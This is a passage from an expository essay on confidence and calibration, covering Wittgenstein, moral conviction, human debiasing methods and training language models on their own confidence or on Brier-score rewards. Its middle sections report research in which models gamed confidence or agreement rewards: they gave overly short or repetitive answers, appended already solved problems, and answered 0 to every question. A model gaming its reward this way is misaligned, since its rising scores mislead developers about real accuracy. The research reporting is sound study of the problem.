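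People can sometimes learn from their own confidence in the same way. Someone who remembers being sure of a date, but has forgotten why, can treat her earlier self as a witness. An experienced radiologist may also be sure that a shadow is a tumour without being able to fully explain why. Her certainty may reflect signs beyond those she can name, so it can add to the evidence she lists. But she can't examine those other signs, so she has to rely on her track record.

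Her record can also give her reason to be less confident. If only 60% of the past diagnoses she was 80% confident in were right, she should be less than 80% confident now, even if she finds no fault in her reading of the film.

### Certainties that have no grounds

In *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last years of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we cannot infer that something is true from how sure we are of it. He compared certainty to a tone of voice: "one does not infer from the tone of voice that one is justified."

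But Wittgenstein also thought that some certainties don't need justification. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who had tried to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands and saying that he knew they were there. Wittgenstein thought Moore was right to be certain but wrong to call this knowledge, because we can give grounds for what we know, and those grounds should be more certain than the claim itself. In ordinary circumstances, nothing Moore could cite is more certain than that he has hands. If he looked and saw none, he would have as much reason to doubt his eyes as to doubt that he had hands.

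Wittgenstein compared such certainties to the hinges on which a door turns. A historian who checks the date of a battle takes for granted that the earth existed long before she was born. She didn't reach that belief by investigation, and if she doubted it, she would have to doubt every document too, so none could settle the date. On this reading, hinge certainties are neither justified nor unjustified, and people show them more in how they act than in what they feel.

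A hinge is exempt from needing grounds because of its role in inquiry, however strongly anyone feels about it, so the exemption doesn't let confidence stand in for justification. Fred can't protect his belief about vaccines by calling it a hinge, since researchers can test vaccines without first assuming that they are safe.

Hinges can differ between communities and change over time, which is a harder problem. One of Wittgenstein's examples was the certainty that nobody had been to the moon, and his notes came out in 1969, the year of the first landing. He also imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and thought that in an argument with them we would eventually run out of reasons and could only try persuasion. Critics see this as relativism. His defenders can answer that he was describing where justification ends, not claiming that every stopping point is equally good.

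### Moral convictions

Many people feel that their moral beliefs need no justification. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) reviews research on *moral convictions*, beliefs that people connect with their basic sense of right and wrong. People see these beliefs as objective facts that everyone should accept, whatever their culture. In a series of experiments the review describes, participants judged everyday actions such as recycling in either moral or practical terms. When they judged in moral terms, they answered faster, gave more extreme ratings and were more inclined to think that everyone should behave the same way.

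People also see a moral claim as more objective when they think others agree with it. As with repeated statements, this can be double counting if the others all learned the claim from the same source.

Moral commitment can also affect how people judge factual evidence. In seven online experiments by Decety and colleagues, 3,570 people in France evaluated scientific reports about discrimination in academic hiring. Participants who were more committed to gender equality found evidence of discrimination against women more convincing, and their prior beliefs didn't fully explain this. They were also more likely to infer such discrimination when the evidence pointed the other way.

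These experiments measured people's commitment but didn't assign it at random, so something else about committed people could explain part of the difference. They also covered only one issue. The review deliberately focuses on the harm that moral conviction does, but acknowledges that it also moves people to stand up against injustice even when they suffer for it.

This research is good evidence that people can experience a belief as plainly true without checking it, but it can't show that their moral beliefs are false or unjustified. Huemer uses phenomenal conservatism to defend ethical intuitionism, arguing that if an act seems wrong, we have some reason to think it is. A reliabilist would want to know how often these impressions are right, but researchers have no list of correct moral answers to compare them with.

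### Training a model on its own confidence

Mathematics has lists of correct answers, so researchers can test what happens when confidence takes the place of a correct answer. Developers often train language models by having them write several solutions to a problem, checking the final answers and making the correct solutions more likely. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed the check and rewarded the model for its own confidence.

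They measured confidence by *self-certainty*, which is higher the more unevenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For a solution of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

self-certainty = −(1 / (*n* × *V*)) × sum of log(*V* × *p*),

where *p* is the probability of each token in the vocabulary at each point in the solution. With a vocabulary of just two words, the score at one point is 0 if each has a probability of 50%, 0.51 if they have 90% and 10%, and 1.61 if they have 99% and 1%.

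In the main experiment, the model wrote seven solutions to each problem. Training made those with above-average self-certainty more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The table compares this reward with two others on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model: one for matching the known answer and one for matching the model's own most common answer.

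| Test | Before training | Known answers | Own most common answer | Own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

All three rewards used the same maths problems. Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding known answers on maths, and better on programming. However, the gain in writing programs depended on the penalty for drifting. Zhao and colleagues tried four settings of this penalty, and with two of them the model scored slightly below its original 9.3% on writing programs. The gain in predicting a program's output appeared with all four.

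Rewarding confidence can improve accuracy because models tend to be more confident in right solutions than in wrong ones. But much of the improvement may come from learning to follow instructions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at first responded to the chat prompt mostly with repetitive nonsense. Its score on school maths rose from 0.2% to 71.1% after 58 updates, far too few for it to have learned the maths from scratch. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the early gains from confidence rewards mainly to better instruction-following, with only a little improvement in reasoning.

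Training on confidence also made Zhao and colleagues' model more confident overall, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than after training on known answers. Training on known answers doesn't prevent overconfidence either, since rewarding only correctness pushes a model towards a single answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) formalizes this argument. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on known answers made Llama-3.1-8B more confident in its responses and narrowed the confidence gap between right and wrong ones.

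### When the gains reverse

The gains from confidence rewards often don't last. Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with three such rewards. Accuracy generally rose for up to about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, using about 17,000 maths problems. With all five, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse until around 1,000 updates. Zhao and colleagues trained their small models for only 58 updates in the main experiment, which may be one reason they saw no collapse there. Settings matter too, because Zhang and colleagues saw a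 decline much sooner with similar problems and the same number per update.

The model can also raise its reward without solving problems better. Shorter solutions tend to have a higher total probability, so rewarding that probability led to overly brief answers. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues also tried scoring confidence with a fixed copy of the original model. By about the 100th update, the model in training had learned to add an extra, already solved problem to its answer. Its score went up and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model was updated along with the model in training.

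A deeper problem is that this kind of training counts the model's confidence as evidence for itself. He and colleagues analyse the case where the reward is for matching the model's own most common answer. If its probability is *p*, and *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting, training fully on that reward gives a new probability of

*p* × e^(1/*β*) / (*p* × e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

Each round multiplies the odds of the model's favourite answer by e^(1/*β*), whether or not the answer is right. If the multiplier is 2, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, then 73%, and passes 95% after five rounds. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. The doctor who kept counting the same X-ray again became more confident in much the same way. The researchers also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, it only became more confident in the answer it already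 preferred. In two it switched from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a model was trained on science questions and rewarded when its attempts at a question agreed. After 846 updates, it answered 0 to unrelated questions. It correctly worked out that one solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it earned the full reward.

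### Why wrong answers don't always cause a collapse

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that training became stable when researchers removed the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, which suggests that wrong answers cause the collapse. But a model can also learn from rewards that are often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that each update combines the effects of many problems, 256 in the main experiment. A single problem contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so the effect of wrong rewards depends on whether their errors add up across problems.

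Errors that are unrelated to each other mostly cancel. If a researcher randomly reverses 30% of the rewards for known answers, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its size (1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4). But when Wilson and colleagues reversed 30% by a rule, penalising the longest correct solutions and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. Errors in the model's most common answers behaved like random errors. Rewarding confident answers did measurably worse, because it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

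This cancelling applies to one update at a time, and the model trained on known answers still ended up more accurate. Over many updates, a small shared error can build up. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that removing the direction of change shared across problems prevented collapse entirely, and that restoring it brought collapse back.

Such a shared error would also explain why small training sets are safer. He and colleagues trained a model for 600 updates on sets of different sizes. It never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512. Even when its most common answer was wrong on nearly all of the 32 problems, it got better at other problems. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the model's answers to those problems without much affecting how it answers others.

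Confidence works as a reward under roughly the conditions a reliabilist would set for trusting it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions: the model must already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. Training can weaken that correlation, so confidence may become a less informative reward over time.

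Some researchers try to make the reward harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards a model for giving the same answer to reworded versions of a question, and *Two is better than one* (2026) combines agreement with confidence. Both report more stable training, but a model that makes the same mistake in every version will still earn the reward.

He and colleagues had more success when the model checked its own work. They used puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. The model wrote a solution, then judged whether it was correct, and that judgment became the reward. The judgments became less accurate at first, as the model learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The model solved more puzzles than one that was rewarded for confidence and did not have to check its arithmetic.

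## Methods that bring confidence closer to the evidence

Ann said 90% for every answer and got 70% right. If she learned to say 70% instead, she would be as well calibrated as Ben without knowing any more. But on an easier test where she got 90% right, her new habit would make her underconfident by 20 points. So when a method reduces overconfidence, we also need to know whether it improves discrimination and whether it works on other kinds of question.

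### Thinking of reasons against an answer

People who consider only the reasons for their answer can correct this by looking for reasons against it. In the first of two experiments by Koriat and colleagues, 73 volunteers answered ten questions in the ordinary way and another ten with a worksheet. On the worksheet, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both possible answers, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason. They then chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. This took about three minutes per question.

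The volunteers were overconfident without the worksheet and much better calibrated with it. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated at 90% or more. Everyone used the worksheet second, so practice could explain the improvement. But in the second experiment, 200 people answered 30 questions in the ordinary way first, and their calibration didn't steadily improve as they went.

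In the second experiment, described earlier, writing a single reason against one's answer helped, though less than the full worksheet did, and writing a reason in favour didn't help. People also found it hard to write reasons against their answers, and 11 of the 66 who had to do so wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. Those who had to write one reason of each kind didn't improve significantly, perhaps because their reason against often just qualified their reason in favour.

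Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried a similar remedy for biased assimilation and for bias in how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite possibility or gave them materials that made it more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This may be because people already believe they are being fair, so an instruction to be fair doesn't tell them what to do differently.

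Later studies have had mixed results. Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just considered. But when some lawyers listed reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case, their calibration didn't improve. Perhaps they had already thought about the other side's arguments. *Known Unknowns* (2015) mentions a group version, in which one member is appointed to argue for the alternative.

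### Giving every outcome a probability

Someone who has to give a 90% range may think mainly about values close to her best guess. In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge instead divided all the possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability of each. For example, a woman predicting tomorrow's highest temperature might answer:

| Below 10°C | 10–14°C | 15–19°C | 20–24°C | 25°C or more |
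|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 45% | 25% | 5% |

The middle three intervals add up to 90%, so her 90% range is 10–24°C, although she never had to name its ends. Ranges calculated this way were less overprecise than ranges people gave directly. People who had used the method also gave better 90% ranges when they were later asked for them directly.

Moore and Healy calculated ranges for quiz scores in a similar way, and their ranges were still too narrow, so the method can leave a good deal of overprecision. It also works only for questions whose possible answers someone can list in advance.

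### Feedback and forecasting practice

Feedback can correct how people turn a feeling of doubt into a number. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Calibration improved, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, which suggests that people mainly learned to adjust their numbers. The benefit didn't carry over to questions on other subjects, even when people answered on the same scale.

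Ordinary feedback doesn't always reduce overconfidence. In three experiments published in 2005, Sieck and Arkes had people use five pieces of information about a prospective juror to judge whether the juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they rarely did. They were highly overconfident and less accurate than the equation. In the first two experiments, neither learning the right answers nor getting feedback on their calibration made them less overconfident.

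In the third experiment, an enhanced form of calibration feedback did reduce overconfidence. Participants then relied more on the equation and made better judgments. Better calibration can make people more willing to use help they would otherwise ignore, even though it gives them no new knowledge.

Forecasting tournaments give people practice on real events. Between 2011 and 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored tournaments in which volunteers predicted world events and organisers graded the predictions by Brier score. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course in probabilistic reasoning, and these forecasters got better scores than those without training.

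This is better evidence than a comparison between weather forecasters and economists, because participants were randomly assigned to the course. It also suggests that general lessons can help with many unrelated questions. However, the course taught several things, including looking up how often similar events had happened. Since the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, a better score alone can't show how much of the benefit came from less overconfidence.

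### When rating one's confidence makes answers more extreme

Asking people how sure they are can make them reflect less. In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 200 people each. Participants judged how much they liked paintings, how far they agreed with general beliefs about the world, or when the paintings were made. Half of each group, chosen at random, also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every answer.

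All the answers were on 21-point scales, which the researchers treated as running from −10 to 10. They measured how extreme an answer was by squaring its distance from the midpoint. These are the averages:

| | Without confidence ratings | With confidence ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for paintings | 21.98 | 26.46 |
| Agreement with general beliefs | 36.96 | 41.90 |
| Estimated dates of paintings | 25.44 | 22.24 |

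In the first experiment, a typical answer was therefore about 5.1 points from the midpoint with confidence ratings and 4.7 without them. Confidence ratings made opinions more extreme but date estimates less extreme, so they don't simply push people towards the ends of a scale. They didn't make the date estimates significantly more accurate.

Double and colleagues suggest that asking people to rate their confidence leads them to stand by their first reaction when they give an opinion, but makes them more cautious when a question has a right answer. The effects were small and only just statistically significant in all three experiments, so the result needs repeating. Extreme opinions can also be justified. For example, one of the statements was that many factors determine a person's behaviour, and someone may have good reason to agree strongly with it. The experiments didn't test whether participants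 became more resistant to evidence, so they don't show that confidence ratings produce conviction.

One recommendation is to ask people why they might be wrong, rather than only how sure they are. Another well-known idea is to ask people to explain in detail how a policy would work, so that they notice gaps in their knowledge. An early study found that this made people's political views more moderate, but Double and colleagues cite three preregistered studies that failed to replicate this finding.

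### Correcting a model's probabilities with one number

If a model's probabilities are generally too high, a researcher can lower them after training without changing the model. The best-known method is *temperature scaling*, which uses the same operation as the temperature setting that controls how varied a language model's answers are. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on programs that classify images and documents.

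A network gives each possible answer *k* a score *z*ₖ, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number, *T*:

probability of answer *k* = e^(*z*ₖ/*T*) / sum of e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all possible answers *j*.

A *T* of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher *T* brings them closer together. With two possible answers, a *T* of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so 90% (9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1) and 99% becomes 91%. For a network with Ann's 90% confidence, a *T* of about 2.6 would lower it to 70%.

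To choose *T*, the researcher runs the network on questions that weren't in its training data and finds the value that gives the right answers the lowest average logarithmic penalty, the same penalty used in pre-training. Guo and colleagues think networks need this correction partly because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its penalty by becoming more confident.

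Temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013 for a network that sorted images into 100 categories. Accuracy didn't change, because the most probable answer stays the most probable whatever *T* is. A correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of one raised the error to 0.255, because it fitted accidental features of the images that the researchers had used to tune it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training.

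When there are two possible answers, temperature scaling also preserves the order of confidence across questions, so AUROC doesn't change. The network's probabilities match its average accuracy more closely, but they are no more useful for telling its mistakes from its correct answers. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used to choose *T* are similar to the ones the network will answer later. If a researcher chose Ann's *T* on one test and she then got only half of another test right, she would still be 70% confident.

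### Rewarding a model for an honest probability

Temperature scaling changes the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens, but not how it has learned to state its confidence when asked. Developers can train that stated confidence with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

To see why this encourages honesty, suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right and states a confidence of *q*. Its penalty is (1 − *q*)² if it is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so its average penalty is

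*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the first term. The second term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability.

Squaring the distance between the stated confidence and the result matters because using the distance itself as the penalty would reward overconfidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then have an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

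The Brier score alone is a dangerous reward, however, because a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers and saying it was 0% confident in them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add the score to the usual reward for being right:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. A model that states its true probability *p* earns *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns nothing.

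Some proper scoring rules don't work in this role. A logarithmic rule also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score about −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had had only pre-training. It learned from 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of them, the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It wrote its reasoning and an answer, then discussed its uncertainty and stated its confidence as a number. The table compares it with the same model before training and with one trained only to give right answers:

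| | Before training | Rewarded for right answers only | Brier term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions like those in training** | | | |
| Right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other tests** | | | |
| Right answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
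| Brier score | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for right answers got 37% of familiar questions wrong and had a Brier score of 0.37, the same score it would have had with 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated its calibration error while barely reducing accuracy. Unlike temperature scaling, it also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

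The benefit only partly carried over to other tests. Calibration error there was less than half that with the ordinary reward, but still seven times as high as on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

Adding the Brier term to the reward improved calibration more than discussing uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained for right answers to discuss its uncertainty, its calibration error on familiar questions fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the discussion.

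Well-calibrated confidence can also improve a model's answers. When the researchers had the model answer each question several times, weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave more right answers than a simple majority vote. The gain came from making better use of information that was already available, as it did for the people who started using Sieck and Arkes's equation.

Other methods don't require retraining. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduces its confidence, and penalties for wrong guesses favor answering "I don't know" when it is unsure. Miao and Ungar cite research in which models gave better-calibrated ratings after considering several possible answers, which is similar to what helped Koriat and colleagues' volunteers. Their own method adjusts the model's internal activity in a separate run after it has answered, because stronger adjustments to its confidence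 while it was solving a problem made its answers worse.

### A failed attempt to teach a small model

Training needs examples of both low and high confidence. Cacioli tried to improve Gemma 3 4B, the small model that reported near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and registered his plan in advance. He had it answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% if none were to 95% if all were. The paper calls this self-consistency, but the method also needs an answer key.

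To avoid teaching the model false answers, he trained it only on questions where its most common answer was right. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those that called for low confidence. The model learned to give 95% confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of his registered plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. It stayed at chance in a comparison model trained on the same confidence figures assigned to the wrong questions, so the improvement depended on matching confidence to difficulty.

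But the model now gave almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time at 95% confidence and 22.3% of the time at 5%, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was still too extreme in both directions. It still got only 49.7% of the trivia questions right. On MMLU, which covers other subjects, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

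### Reasoning models that use only a few high numbers

More training can run into a similar problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models rarely stated a confidence below 50%, even when they were wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it produces, so a model that almost never states 40% confidence has little chance to learn that 40% would earn a better reward.

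In their simplified analysis, the strength of the push towards any number is

how often the model states it × (its average reward − the model's average reward overall).

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question, and it says it is 95% confident in 99 of 100 attempts and 40% confident in the other. By this formula, the push towards saying 40% is about a twenty-fifth as strong as it would be if the model gave each number half the time.

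Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To solve this, the researchers teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers assign each right answer a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100%, and each wrong answer a confidence halfway between that rate and 0%. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, its right answers get 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 answers is still 60%. The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, without having it imitate the reasoning behind wrong answers.

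The table shows the effects of this preparation and of Damani and colleagues' reward, separately and together. All the training questions were about maths, and the new subjects ranged from trivia to reading comprehension.

| | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | New subjects: calibration error | New subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Preparation only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
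| Reward only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Preparation, then reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues write that the reward alone didn't improve discrimination during training, but it raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on their final maths tests. The reward therefore seems to work better than their account suggests, although the preparation clearly helps too.

On new subjects, the preparation alone nearly halved calibration error but made discrimination worse. A developer who checked only calibration error would have counted this as a success. Even with both kinds of training, calibration error was twice as high on new subjects as on maths. Anyone who wants to rely on such a model's confidence in medicine or law would therefore first have to test it in that field.
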